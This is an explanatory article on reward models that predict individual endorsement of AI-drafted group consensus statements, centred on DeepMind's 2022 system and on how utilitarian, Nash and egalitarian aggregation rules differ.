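# Reward models that predict cross-group endorsement of generated consensus statements

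## How a model can predict whether a group will accept a statement

A consensus statement is a short text that the members of a group can accept as their shared view on a question. Since 2022, several research teams have built systems in which a language model drafts statements and a second model predicts how much each member would agree with them, before anyone in the group has read them. The system then combines these predictions and keeps the draft, or set of drafts, that scores best. These systems draw on machine learning from human preferences to make the predictions, and on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to combine them.

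*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why ordinary voting cannot do this job alone. First, a ballot needs a list of options fixed in advance. The 2016 Brexit referendum offered the status quo or a clean break, so nobody could vote for an intermediate arrangement, even if more people would have supported one. Second, a ballot records preferences only over the listed options, so it doesn't show how the same voters would respond to a text written afterwards. A language model can help with both problems by writing options that nobody listed and by predicting, from what people have written, how they would respond to texts they have never seen.

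### The four steps

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, describe an early system from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Later systems vary the parts but keep the sequence:

1. People write opinions. Each member of a small group types a short paragraph on a question such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?"
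2. A language model reads the question and the opinions and generates several candidate statements.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, takes one person's opinion and one candidate and outputs a score for that person's predicted endorsement. With five people and 16 candidates it produces 80 scores.
4. A rule combines the scores for each candidate into a result for the group and selects the winner, which goes back to the people for their real verdict.

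In the speed-limit case, one participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones reduced and better enforced. A second wanted lower limits, to cut pollution, fuel use and deaths. A third was mostly content and liked the reductions around schools. The system's statement was that current limits are appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter where there are many pedestrians, and that there should be more education about how speed affects fuel use and pollution. It leaves out the second participant's demand for lower limits but includes two of the reasons for it, fuel use and pollution, in the education proposal.

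AI developers have an interest in this work because a statement that a group endorses can become a rule for an AI system. A company can put it in the document that sets out how its model should behave, or train the model on it directly. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, in which a roughly representative sample of the US public proposed and evaluated principles for a model. Anthropic trained a research model on a lightly edited version of the list, and later used only one of the clauses in training a deployed model. While those participants evaluated the principles themselves, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes using personalised reward models in place of jury members, so that the models' predictions feed into how developers align a model.

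### How a reward model learns

A reward model is usually a language model with its last part replaced: instead of producing the next word, it outputs a single number for the text in front of it. The common way to train one uses comparisons. People see two texts and choose one, and training adjusts the model until the texts they chose tend to get the higher numbers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers text A to text B depends on the gap between their scores:

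$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two texts have equal scores, the model gives each a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring text's probability to about 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to about 88%. The training penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scored the chosen text 2 points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scored it 2 points below. In the second case, training strongly adjusts the scores in the opposite direction.

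The same procedure can use ratings if they are converted to pairs. Participants in the DeepMind study rated their agreement with six candidate statements each on a seven-point scale, and six ratings yield 15 pairs. The researchers dropped ties and the ratings of people who had been inconsistent when they rated the same statements twice, then trained the model to predict the preferred statement in each remaining pair. Someone who rated two statements 7 and 1 contributes the same comparison as someone who rated them 5 and 4, so the conversion discards how strongly each person preferred one statement to the other.

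Most reward models pool comparisons from many people and learn one score per text. That works badly when people want different things. In the simplest case, one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one, another prefers the reverse, and a shared model scores the two answers about equally, which satisfies neither user (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*). According to *PEBS* (2026), a model that pools raters' judgments fits an average rater who corresponds to no actual person, and its accuracy for individuals can suffer even when its overall accuracy looks high.

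A shared reward model would not work for a consensus system, because it would give every member of the group the same score for a given candidate, leaving nothing to combine. Bakker and colleagues therefore gave the model an extra input, the person's own written opinion. The candidate "We should enforce speed limits more strictly" can then score high when paired with one opinion and low when paired with another. The reward model receives one opinion at a time, whereas the generator receives all of them. The training data also included candidates that the generator had written without access to some members' opinions. Those members also rated these candidates, so the reward model could learn how people react to statements written without their input.

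There is another way to personalise, which works from a person's past choices instead of their prose. The model learns a handful of shared scoring functions (one might track formality, another brevity) and gives each user a set of weights on them:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the text, $\phi_k$ the shared functions and $w_{u,k}$ the weights of user $u$. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* builds its jurors this way. It is difficult to get enough data from each user to estimate their weights. Lee and colleagues point out that users in PRISM, a widely used preference dataset, have only 5.7 conversations each on average. If the model uses a written opinion instead, it doesn't need a history. A newcomer can type a paragraph and the model can score candidates for them at once, though the scores then depend on how well they have put their view into words.

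How accurate such predictions are is a separate matter, and recent results outside the consensus setting give some reason for caution. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports an attempt to train reward models that judge how well a chatbot's reply suits a particular user. <br>

The small reward models in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. Stronger general-purpose models used as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did about as well. The figure does not directly apply to predicting endorsement of a group statement, because the task is different and even trained human annotators agreed with one another only moderately. But it does suggest that a newer model will not necessarily predict well what people like.

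### Combining scores and combining rankings

Once every person has a predicted score for every candidate, the system can combine the scores themselves or first reduce them to rankings. A formula that turns individual scores into one group score, such as their mean, minimum or product, is a social welfare function. A voting procedure that works from rankings or approvals is a social choice rule. The two can disagree about the same group. Take three people and two candidates, scored out of seven:

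| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Mean | 3.67 | 4.67 |

The mean favours B, but a majority vote on the rankings favours A by two to one. Now suppose that Person 3 has the same order of preference but avoids the ends of the scale, and scores A 3 and B 4. The means become 4.33 for A and 4 for B, so A wins on both methods, even though nobody's ranking has changed.

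Adding up scores therefore assumes that a point means the same thing for everyone. Bakker and colleagues state that they make this assumption for simplicity. *PEBS* starts from evidence that people use a 0–100 rating scale differently. Training on comparisons adds another problem, because comparisons determine only the differences between one person's scores. Adding 3 to every score for Person 1 would fit that person's choices equally well. This shift raises every statement's mean by the same amount, so it cannot change which statement has the highest mean, but it can change which statement wins under a rule based on the lowest score in the group.

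Rankings remove the problem by discarding the size of the gaps. DeepMind's later system, the Habermas Machine, combines predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs. However, a ranking records that Person 3 prefers B, but not that they may find A close to intolerable.

Both approaches can pick either a single statement, which has to be tolerable to nearly everyone, or a slate of several statements that together represent a population. Fish and colleagues chose a slate of five to portray the views of 100 US residents on abortion policy. The statements on such a slate can contradict one another. Taking the five highest-scoring statements would not be enough, because if 60% of people share a view, all five could be paraphrases of it. A rule for choosing slates therefore has to track which people the chosen statements already represent.

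### Selecting a statement or training the generator

A reward model can steer a language model in two ways. In reranking, also known as best-of-N sampling, the generator writes several candidates, the reward model and the combining rule score them, and the system keeps the best. This leaves the generator unchanged. The other way is to train the generator on the reward model's scores, usually by reinforcement learning, so that it learns to write high-scoring statements on the first attempt.

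Bakker and colleagues chose to rerank 16 candidates, mainly for flexibility. An operator who wants to give more weight to the least satisfied member can change the formula and rerank, whereas a generator trained for one formula would need retraining. They also cite earlier work in which reranking did as well as reinforcement learning or better. They did train their generator on candidates that participants had rated highly for quality, but they left agreement ratings out of that filter so that reranking could select among different stances.

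Reranking can only find a good statement if the generator has written one. If none of the 16 drafts contains a compromise that the group would have welcomed, the system still returns the best of them.

### Broad support and bridging

The rules so far treat the group as a collection of individuals, but some systems also consider the camps those individuals belong to. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, use "bridging" for anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. Nobody can measure that directly for each text, so designers mostly use diverse approval as a proxy, ranking a text high when people who would normally disagree all approve of it. Ovadya and Thorburn caution that the evidence for this proxy is limited.

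Suppose that 100 people divide into two opposed camps of 50. Statement A has 60 supporters, all 50 members of the first camp and 10 of the second. Statement B has 50 supporters, 25 from each camp. A majority vote chooses A. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe a simple bridging rule, max-min agreement, which ranks each statement by its lowest rate of agreement in any camp:

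$$a_{\min}(s) = \min_{G}\, a(s,G)$$

where $a(s,G)$ is the share of camp $G$ that agrees with statement $s$. A gets 20%, its rate in the second camp, and B gets 50%, so B wins with ten fewer supporters and without a majority. Taking the minimum over individuals would not do the same work, since both statements have people who reject them outright.

Konya and colleagues counted this way because they expected unequal numbers from each side in their 2024 process, which involved more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. A simple headcount would have given the larger side more influence. Their process also predicted agreement, but it used a different method from the DeepMind system. Participants voted on a sample of one another's statements, and an algorithm predicted the missing votes from the pattern of votes cast. GPT-4 models then turned the statements with the widest support into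 polished texts. In the final vote, each published statement had at least 84% agreement on both sides.

The result of a bridging rule depends on how people are divided into groups. If the same 100 people are divided by age instead, A's 60 supporters might be 30 of the 50 younger people and 30 of the 50 older ones, while B's are again 25 and 25. A would then win by 60% to 50%. Adding more groups doesn't solve the problem. Konya and colleagues found that one low prediction for one subgroup, which may be mistaken, can rule out a statement that bridges the main divide. *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes the algorithm behind the Community Notes feature on X, avoids fixed groups and infers a continuous range of viewpoints from how people rate, but the result still depends on how the data divide people. Ovadya and Thorburn list as an open problem how a system could tell a deep political divide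 from a harmless one, such as that between librarians and people who like fishing.

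## DeepMind's 2022 consensus model

Systems that score draft statements with a personalised reward model are based on one that Bakker and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2022. Its successor, the Habermas Machine, has the same two trained parts but uses a different rule to combine the predictions. Both parts of the 2022 system are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Chinchilla has been out of date for years, so the system's results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The training procedure is still relevant, and so is an experiment that tests whether a generated consensus depends on what the group members wrote.

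### Questions, groups and ratings

The researchers needed many questions on which people would disagree. They wrote 152 by hand, such as whether to ban short-haul flights within the UK or cut the subsidy to the BBC, and prompted Chinchilla with ten of these at a time to produce more. They then read all 3,500 results and removed questions that made no sense, needed technical knowledge or rested on a false assumption. They also removed questions that seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, for example about race, religion or disability. That left 2,922. The system was therefore never trained or tested on some of the questions on which a group would find it hardest to agree. To test the system on unfamiliar subjects, the team sorted the questions by topic and kept 302, covering 14 topics, out of training.

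Participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform and worked in groups of four or five, with four questions per group. They had five minutes to write between 10 and 200 words on each question, and the text box blocked pasting. If someone missed the deadline, the group went on without that person's opinion, so the generator had to handle three, four or five opinions.

Each participant then rated the candidate statements on two seven-point scales, one for agreement and one for quality, with their own opinion still on the screen. The researchers asked them to judge quality regardless of whether they agreed. Every statement appeared twice, in a new random order the second time. To filter out people who were answering more or less at random, the researchers excluded anyone whose two sets of ratings matched too poorly. About a third of participants failed this check, leaving 1,028 of 1,524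 in the training data and 1,164 of 1,687 in the evaluations.

### Training the generator on quality

Chinchilla wrote the first drafts without any extra training. The zero-shot prompt described a citizens' jury, listed the question and the opinions, and ended where the jury's consensus view should follow. The few-shot prompt added three worked examples from earlier groups. After participants rated these drafts, the researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla on those with a mean quality rating above 5 ("somewhat good quality"). (The paper's main text gives the threshold as 6, but the appendix, which describes tests of several thresholds, gives 5.) No human wrote any model answers. The first round yielded 1,525 drafts for training, and a second round, using the fine-tuned model, added 2,355.

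This filter used ratings of quality, not agreement, because the team hoped to teach the generator what a clear, well-argued statement looks like without teaching it which side to take. Suppose that most participants oppose a ban on smoking at home. Filtering on agreement would have filled the training set with statements against the ban, and the generator might have learned to write those for any group, including one where most people want a ban. All 16 drafts could then take the same side. The researchers also shuffled the order of the opinions for each draft, which made the drafts more varied and kept the generator from depending on which opinion came first.

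### From one person's ratings to training pairs

The team trained the reward model on comparisons, a method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between short video clips. Bakker and colleagues took their comparisons from the agreement ratings instead of asking people to compare two statements.

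One of their published examples shows how this works. A group of four answered the question "Should smoking be banned in the home?" Participant 3 wanted a ban. The other three opposed one, though Participants 1 and 4 worried about smoking near children. The group rated four statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The ratings below come from an evaluation, but the conversion is the same for training data.

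| Statement and its source | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban smoking in public places but not at home (fine-tuned, reranked) | 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Ban it at home if children are present (fine-tuned, not reranked) | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Ban it at home (few-shot prompt) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| A ban at home is the wrong measure (zero-shot prompt) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Participant 1's four ratings make six pairs. The researchers discarded pairs whose ratings were only one point apart, which removes three of the six (5 and 4, 4 and 3, 3 and 2). In the remaining three, the reranked statement beats both prompted ones, and the statement about children beats the few-shot one. The paper's main text mentions only the removal of ties, but the appendix gives this stricter rule and explains that the model trained faster and predicted better without the one-point differences,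 even on test data that included them. The remaining pairs all count equally, so a pair rated 5 and 3 counts as much as a pair rated 7 and 1.

In the last row of the table, the three people who opposed a ban somewhat disagreed with a statement that opposes a ban, and the one person who wanted a ban somewhat agreed with it. They may have misread the statement or reacted to some other part of it. Either way, the reward model learns from ratings like these, and a consistency check won't catch someone who misreads the same text twice.

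After both rounds the researchers had 10,434 pairs. The training loss, known as cross-entropy, is the average Bradley–Terry penalty over these pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,\,o,\,c^{+},\,c^{-})\in D} \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r_\theta(q,o,c^{+})\,-\,r_\theta(q,o,c^{-})\right)}}$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $q$ the question, $o$ the rater's opinion, $c^{+}$ the statement the rater scored higher, $c^{-}$ the one the rater scored lower, and $r_\theta$ the reward model with parameters $\theta$. The fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability that the rater prefers $c^{+}$. Both scores in a pair use the same opinion, so training never compares one person's score with another's.

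The smoking example also shows why the opinion has to be in the formula. Participant 1 preferred the reranked statement to the few-shot one, and Participant 3 preferred the few-shot one. A model without access to their opinions must give both people the same gap $d$ between the two scores, and its total penalty for the two comparisons is

$$\log(1+e^{-d}) + \log(1+e^{d}).$$

The total penalty is smallest at $d = 0$, where it is about 1.39, so the best such a model can do is score the two statements equally. A model that receives the opinions can score the reranked statement 2 points higher for Participant 1 and 2 points lower for Participant 3, which reduces the total penalty to about 0.25.

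To handle noisy judgments, Bakker and colleagues removed raters who seemed unreliable and close pairs before training. Christiano and colleagues instead kept ties, treating them as an even split between the two options, and assumed a 10% chance that a person had answered at random.

### One opinion for the reward model, all of them for the generator

The generator needs every opinion because it is meant to produce a position that combines them. The reward model only predicts how one person will respond. If it received all five opinions at once, it would need another input to specify whose response to predict. Because it receives one opinion at a time, the same model works for a group of any size, and an explicit formula determines how much each person counts. If a single network took in all the opinions and produced one score for the group, nobody could tell how it had weighed them.

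This arrangement also suits the small amount of data per person. The 10,434 pairs amount to roughly ten for each participant who passed the consistency check, far too few to train a separate model for every person. Bakker and colleagues instead train one model on everybody's pairs, and only the opinion in the input makes the score personal. Two people who write the same opinion therefore receive the same predictions, even if they disagree on points it leaves out. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses the same loss but fits a separate reward model for each user on that user's own comparisons.

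The number of pairs also overstates the dataset's variety, because one statement can appear in many pairs. The researchers stopped training before the model had gone through all the pairs once, because most of the statements had already appeared several times and the model was starting to overfit, or learn peculiarities of the training data. On the evaluation data, it predicted people's preferences better than six simple rules, such as always choosing the longer statement or the one that shares the most words with the person's opinion. The second round of data collection improved its accuracy by only about one percentage point. The team stopped after that round, partly because further rounds were expensive.

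The system reranks its drafts while the participants wait and returns the one with the highest mean score. The researchers also tried ranking by the minimum or the product of the scores, but neither did measurably better than the mean, even on the measure it was meant to maximize. Choosing one draft out of 16 is fairly weak selection, and a much more intensive search for high scores would be more likely to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

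### What the groups preferred

In one experiment, 224 participants rated statements from six systems. The full system's statement received a higher mean agreement rating from the group than the zero-shot prompt's in 82.0% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 76.6% to 87.5%) and the few-shot prompt's in 79.9% (73.9% to 85.6%).

These margins are large partly because the baselines were weak. In one case, four members of a group of five supported government subsidies for house prices, at least under certain conditions, but the zero-shot model produced a two-sentence statement that the government should not subsidise them. A current model given the same prompt would be a much stronger baseline. Even in 2022, size mattered less than training. When the team fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter version and gave it a reward model of the same size, it beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model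 about 75% of the time and lost to the full-size system in only 59.4% of comparisons. The small version was trained on data that the large model had generated, so this doesn't show that a small model could have done as well without that data.

The fairest test of the reward model is to compare the full system with the same fine-tuned generator writing a single draft. The full system's advantage is smaller here than it is over the prompted models, and Bakker and colleagues describe it as similar in size to the large system's 59.4% win rate over the small one. The advantage also held on topics kept out of training, where reranking raised the odds that a participant would give a higher agreement rating by about 30% (an estimate of 0.26 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.07). Much of the lead over the prompted models therefore comes from fine-tuning on quality, and predicting individual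 endorsement adds a smaller amount.

The results differ when the measure is unanimity. Participants also rated a "position statement", which was the question turned into a claim, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads." The researchers called a question divisive for a group if at least one member took the opposite side from the others on this claim. About half of the questions were divisive. The researchers then counted the divisive rounds in which every member at least somewhat agreed with the generated statement, and how often it divided the group less than the position statement.

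| System | Unanimous support | Less divisive than the position statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 33.8% | 54.6% |
| Few-shot prompt | 31.6% | 53.1% |
| Fine-tuned, not reranked | 31.9% | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuned and reranked | 40.8% | 65.6% |

Fine-tuning on quality raised agreement in general but did not visibly increase unanimity. Unanimity rose with reranking, which makes sense because only that step uses a separate prediction for each person. The increase was moderate, and the confidence intervals for the fine-tuned versions without and with reranking overlap slightly (26.8% to 36.9% and 35.4% to 46.2%). The reranked version won unanimous support in 40.8% of these rounds, but even a plain prompt did so in about a third. A single dissenter was enough to make a question divisive, and "somewhat agree" counted as support.

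### Comparison with human writing

The team also asked participants to rate opinions that people had written. Groups preferred the best model statement to the best human opinion about 65% of the time. This doesn't show that the system wrote better compromises than people can, because the people had been asked for their own views, not for a compromise. DeepMind compared only the successor system with people who were asked to write a statement that everyone could accept.

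The line between model statements and human opinions is also less clear than this comparison suggests. In the house-price example, the full system's consensus statement opens with a sentence in favour of subsidies and then repeats one participant's opinion almost word for word, including the first person singular and a remark about not wanting the policy to be "a handout to the idle". The authors chose this example at random from the divisive questions in the experiment with 224 people. Four of the five group members supported some form of subsidy, so the copied opinion may well have been a fair choice. But the statement left out the view of the fifth member, who thought that the government should leave house prices alone.

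Reranking can't prevent this if a copied opinion scores higher than the other drafts. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, make a more general criticism of systems that first generate statements and then apply a fair procedure to them. They object that the available compromises depend on the language model, and nobody can inspect how it produces them. They direct this at the Habermas Machine and at generative social choice, but it applies equally to the 2022 model. In their alternative, a language model represents each member and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A search then looks for the text that maximizes the lowest total score among the members. Blair and Larson report better results for the worst-off member than with the Habermas Machine, but they measure a member's welfare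 by the probability that the member's language model gives to the text, not by a person's rating.

### What happened when the system left people out

High agreement ratings could show only that the system writes agreeable prose, which might please most groups whatever their members had said. To test for this, Bakker and colleagues generated statements from the opinions of only some members of a group, then had all the members rate them without telling them that anyone had been left out. If the statements were generic, the excluded members should have agreed with them as much as the included members did.

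The excluded members, whose opinions the system had not used, agreed less with the statements, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated the quality of the statements about the same, with a difference of 0.10 points (interval −0.05 to 0.25).

This is good evidence that the content of the statements depends on what people write. The gap of about half a point is half the distance between "somewhat agree" and "agree", but it is an average over people in different situations. Someone who was left out but shared the views of an included member would have lost very little, so the loss for a person with an unusual opinion may have been larger. The test also doesn't show whether the system gives reasonable weight to everyone it includes. In the smoking example, the system had Participant 3's opinion but still returned a statement that rejected what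 Participant 3 wanted.

Another possible reason for the gap is that some of the included members agreed more because they recognised their own words. The system sometimes copies phrases from the opinions, and participants could see their own opinion as they rated. The researchers could have checked this by having the system paraphrase every opinion before generating a statement, which would have changed the wording but kept the positions.

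### Doubts about the ratings and the participants

Bakker and colleagues raise the possibility that quality ratings are a proxy for agreement. If people rate statements they agree with as higher quality, the filter for the generator's training data lets popular positions through more often and the generator learns to favour them, which the team wanted to avoid by leaving agreement out. The exclusion test is evidence against a strong effect, because agreement fell by nearly half a point while quality ratings barely moved. But the data are compatible with a drop in quality of up to a quarter of a point, so there may still be a small bias, which could build up over the 3,880 statements that the researchers used for fine-tuning.

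People may also agree more readily with a statement because it is well written. On the unfamiliar topics, the generator fine-tuned on quality alone, without reranking, raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 40% compared with the few-shot prompt. Some of that increase probably came from clearer statements that captured the group's position better, and some may have come from polished writing, but these ratings don't distinguish the two effects.

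The 2022 paper's other reservation concerns its participants, who were all UK crowdworkers. They were used to online tasks, the questions were about British policy, and a third of them were excluded from the data for inconsistent ratings. The study of the successor system, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), again drew most of its participants from a crowdsourcing platform, but added a demographically representative sample of the UK population. This helps make the participants more representative, but it does not show how people would rate such a statement if it were going to become a policy they had to live with.

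## Utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash objectives compared

The 2022 system returned the draft with the highest mean predicted score, but the mean is only one setting of the formula that Bakker and colleagues used. They combined scores with the isoelastic family of social welfare functions, in which a single number, α, sets how much extra weight goes to the people with the lowest scores. During training they drew α at random from a log-normal distribution, so the system selected statements under many different weightings. If a statement has the scores $u_1,\ldots,u_n$ from $n$ people, all above zero, its group score is

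$$W_\alpha = \Bigl(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \cdots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\Bigr)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

At α = 0 this is the ordinary mean, the utilitarian objective. At α = 1 the outer exponent is undefined, but the formula has a limit there. When $1-\alpha$ is a tiny number ε, $u^{\varepsilon}$ is close to $1+\varepsilon\log u$, and the logarithm of the group score approaches the mean of the individual logarithms:

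$$\log W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log u_i, \qquad W_1 = (u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n)^{1/n}$$

This is the geometric mean, also known as Nash welfare after John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. It ranks statements in the same order as the product of their scores. As α grows towards infinity, the lowest score dominates the sum and the result approaches the minimum, which is the egalitarian objective. Some papers, including *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), write the same family with $p = 1-\alpha$. That paper also adds a tie-break for the egalitarian case, in which options with the same lowest score are compared on their next lowest.

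### What each objective protects

Suppose that five people score three statements out of seven.

| Statement | Scores | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.8 | 2,401 | 1 |
| B | 6, 6, 5, 5, 4 | 5.2 | 3,600 | 4 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 3,125 | 5 |

Statement A has the highest mean, B the highest product and C the highest minimum. A ranks first when α is below about 0.7, B when it is between about 0.7 and 3.4, and C when it is higher.

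The mean counts a point the same whoever gets it, so four enthusiastic people can outweigh one who rejects the statement. The minimum depends only on the least satisfied person's score. The product lies between them because it responds to proportional changes: raising someone from 1 to 2 doubles it, while raising someone from 6 to 7 adds only 17%. It therefore penalises A heavily for Person 5's score of 1. But it doesn't select C, which would raise Person 5 from 4 to 5 and lower Persons 1 and 2 by a point each.

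For a text that claims to express a whole group's view, A is hard to defend. But there are serious arguments for adding up utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates the classic one, a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person has consistent preferences over gambles, which a utility function can represent, and that the group's preferences are consistent in the same way and treat everybody alike. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Under those conditions the group's welfare has to be the sum of the individual utilities. The theorem gives a designer a way to combine such utilities once they are known, but it doesn't show that a reward model's output is one of them, since reward models learn from choices between texts rather than gambles.

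*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes how Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls reached opposite conclusions from a similar starting point. Both imagined people choosing rules for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who in it they would be. Harsanyi thought they should maximise the value they could expect on average, while Rawls thought they should make the worst position as good as possible.

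The sum can also fail to favor a compromise. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equal camps and three options. One camp values the options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other at 0, ½ and 1. The sum is 1 for every option, so a utilitarian rule is indifferent between the middle option and either camp's favorite. The product and the minimum both choose the middle option, because each of the other options has a value of 0 for one camp.

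### Adding a constant to one person's scores

Every comparison in the worked example assumes that the absolute scores are meaningful. Training a reward model on pairs of statements does not justify this assumption, because adding a constant to all of one person's scores fits the training data equally well. The constant can't change the ranking by mean, but it can change the winner under the egalitarian and Nash objectives. If the fifth person's scores in the example all rise by 6, A becomes 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, while B becomes 6, 6, 5, 5, 10 and C becomes 5, 5, 5, 5, 11. Statement A now wins under all three objectives, although Person 5 still likes it least and nobody's choices between statements have changed.

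| Change to the scores | Mean selects | Product selects | Minimum selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Add 6 to Person 5's scores | A | A | A |
| Subtract 6 from Person 1's scores | A | A | A |
| Add 2 to everybody's scores | A | A | C |
| Multiply Person 5's scores by 6 | C | B | A |

Subtracting 6 from Person 1's scores shows how an egalitarian rule can protect the wrong person. Person 1's scores become 1, 0 and −1, the lowest or joint lowest in the group for every statement. The rule therefore ranks the statements in Person 1's order of preference and selects A, the statement that Person 5 rejects. Subtracting a large enough constant from any one member's scores would likewise make the rule follow that member's preferences.

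The multiplication in the last row differs because it alters the gaps between scores, which the training data do constrain. But a gap measures how predictable a person's choices are, and is only weak evidence of how much the person cares. Someone with a mild preference that shows clearly in their written opinion may get larger gaps than someone with strong feelings and a vague opinion. Scaling one person's scores affects the mean too. Doubling Person 5's scores makes the three statements tie, and multiplying them by more than two makes C the winner.

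Within this family, only the utilitarian objective is independent of each person's zero point, and only Nash welfare is independent of each person's scale. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes scale independence as a practical advantage, because nobody has to tune the relative scales. The egalitarian minimum depends on both the zero point and the scale. The choice of objective therefore also determines which errors in the reward model matter.

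Bargaining theory offers a partial remedy. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) lists a version of Nash welfare that first subtracts what each party would get if no agreement were reached, known as the disagreement point $d_i$:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-d_i)$$

A constant added to Person 5's scores also raises $d_5$, so it cancels, and rescaling those scores multiplies every statement's product by the same factor, so neither changes which statement wins. People usually want this property because they believe that one person's utility can't be meaningfully compared with another's. A consensus system could imitate the method by scoring one reference text for each member and subtracting that score from the member's other scores. The winner could then depend on the text chosen. In the example, B wins if the reference text scores 0 for everyone, but A wins if it scores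 −2 for everyone, because each person's scores then rise by 2, as the table shows. DeepMind's later system avoids these problems by combining rankings instead.

### How the 2022 system scaled its scores

The Nash objective also needs positive scores. If scores can be negative, a statement that some people reject can have a higher product than one everybody likes. For example, the scores −3, −3, 5, 5 and 5 multiply to 1,125, while five scores of 4 multiply to 1,024. Bakker and colleagues don't say how they handled this. Their paper describes a linear output layer, which can produce negative numbers, and mentions no step that shifts or rescales the scores before the system multiplies them. Their 2023 slides illustrate the utilitarian and egalitarian objectives with reward-model scores on a scale from −10 to 10. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that the team did not think of the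 scores as inherently positive.

One obvious way to make the scores positive would have removed the difference between two of the objectives. If the system replaces each score $r_i$ with $e^{r_i}$, the product becomes

$$\prod_{i} e^{r_i} = e^{\sum_i r_i},$$

which puts the statements in exactly the same order as the mean of the original scores. Whether the system's default rule is utilitarian or Nash therefore depends on whether one treats $r$ or $e^r$ as a person's utility. Comparisons between texts can't settle that, since both versions predict the same choices.

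Because all members share one model, people with similar opinions probably get similar constant offsets in their scores. But nothing in the training pushes those offsets to match how satisfied people are, so a person who dislikes every draft won't necessarily get lower scores than a person who likes them all.

### Why the three objectives performed alike

Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three objectives when people rated the winning drafts. In the paper's appendix, the drafts chosen under the utilitarian objective scored higher on egalitarian welfare than those chosen under the egalitarian objective. Because the differences were not reliable, this isn't evidence that choosing by the mean is better for the least satisfied member.

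The authors' explanation is that people's scores are correlated. If a clear, moderate draft pleases everyone more than a confused one, all three rules will select it. This is plausible, and *Intuitions of Compromise* gives some idea of how often the choice of rule matters. Moore and colleagues applied the sum and the product to three existing datasets, and the two rules gave different results in 15%, 1% and 0.7% of cases. Even with randomly generated outcomes for three groups and three proposals, the results differed only about 17% of the time. A system with 16 drafts gives the rules more chances to differ, so these figures are only a rough guide. But suppose two rules chose different drafts in 15% of rounds, and the choice changed the lowest rating by half a point each time. The average lowest rating over all rounds would move by less than 0.08 points, far too little to detect with the precision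 of DeepMind's exclusion test, whose confidence interval was about half a point wide.

The 16 drafts may also have been too similar. An egalitarian rule can't return a statement like C if the generator has written only variations on A. The best available evidence comes from a later system with a different generator, in which Blair and Larson selected the best of several drafts for the worst-off member. They compared drafts by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model that represents that member (lower is better). Average perplexity fell from 18.6 with one draft to 9.0 with ten and 6.9 with twenty, and did not improve further with fifty. Independent samples can therefore differ enough for selection to help the worst-off member, and 16 is not obviously too few. This doesn't show that Chinchilla's drafts varied as much, or that they varied in which members they favoured.

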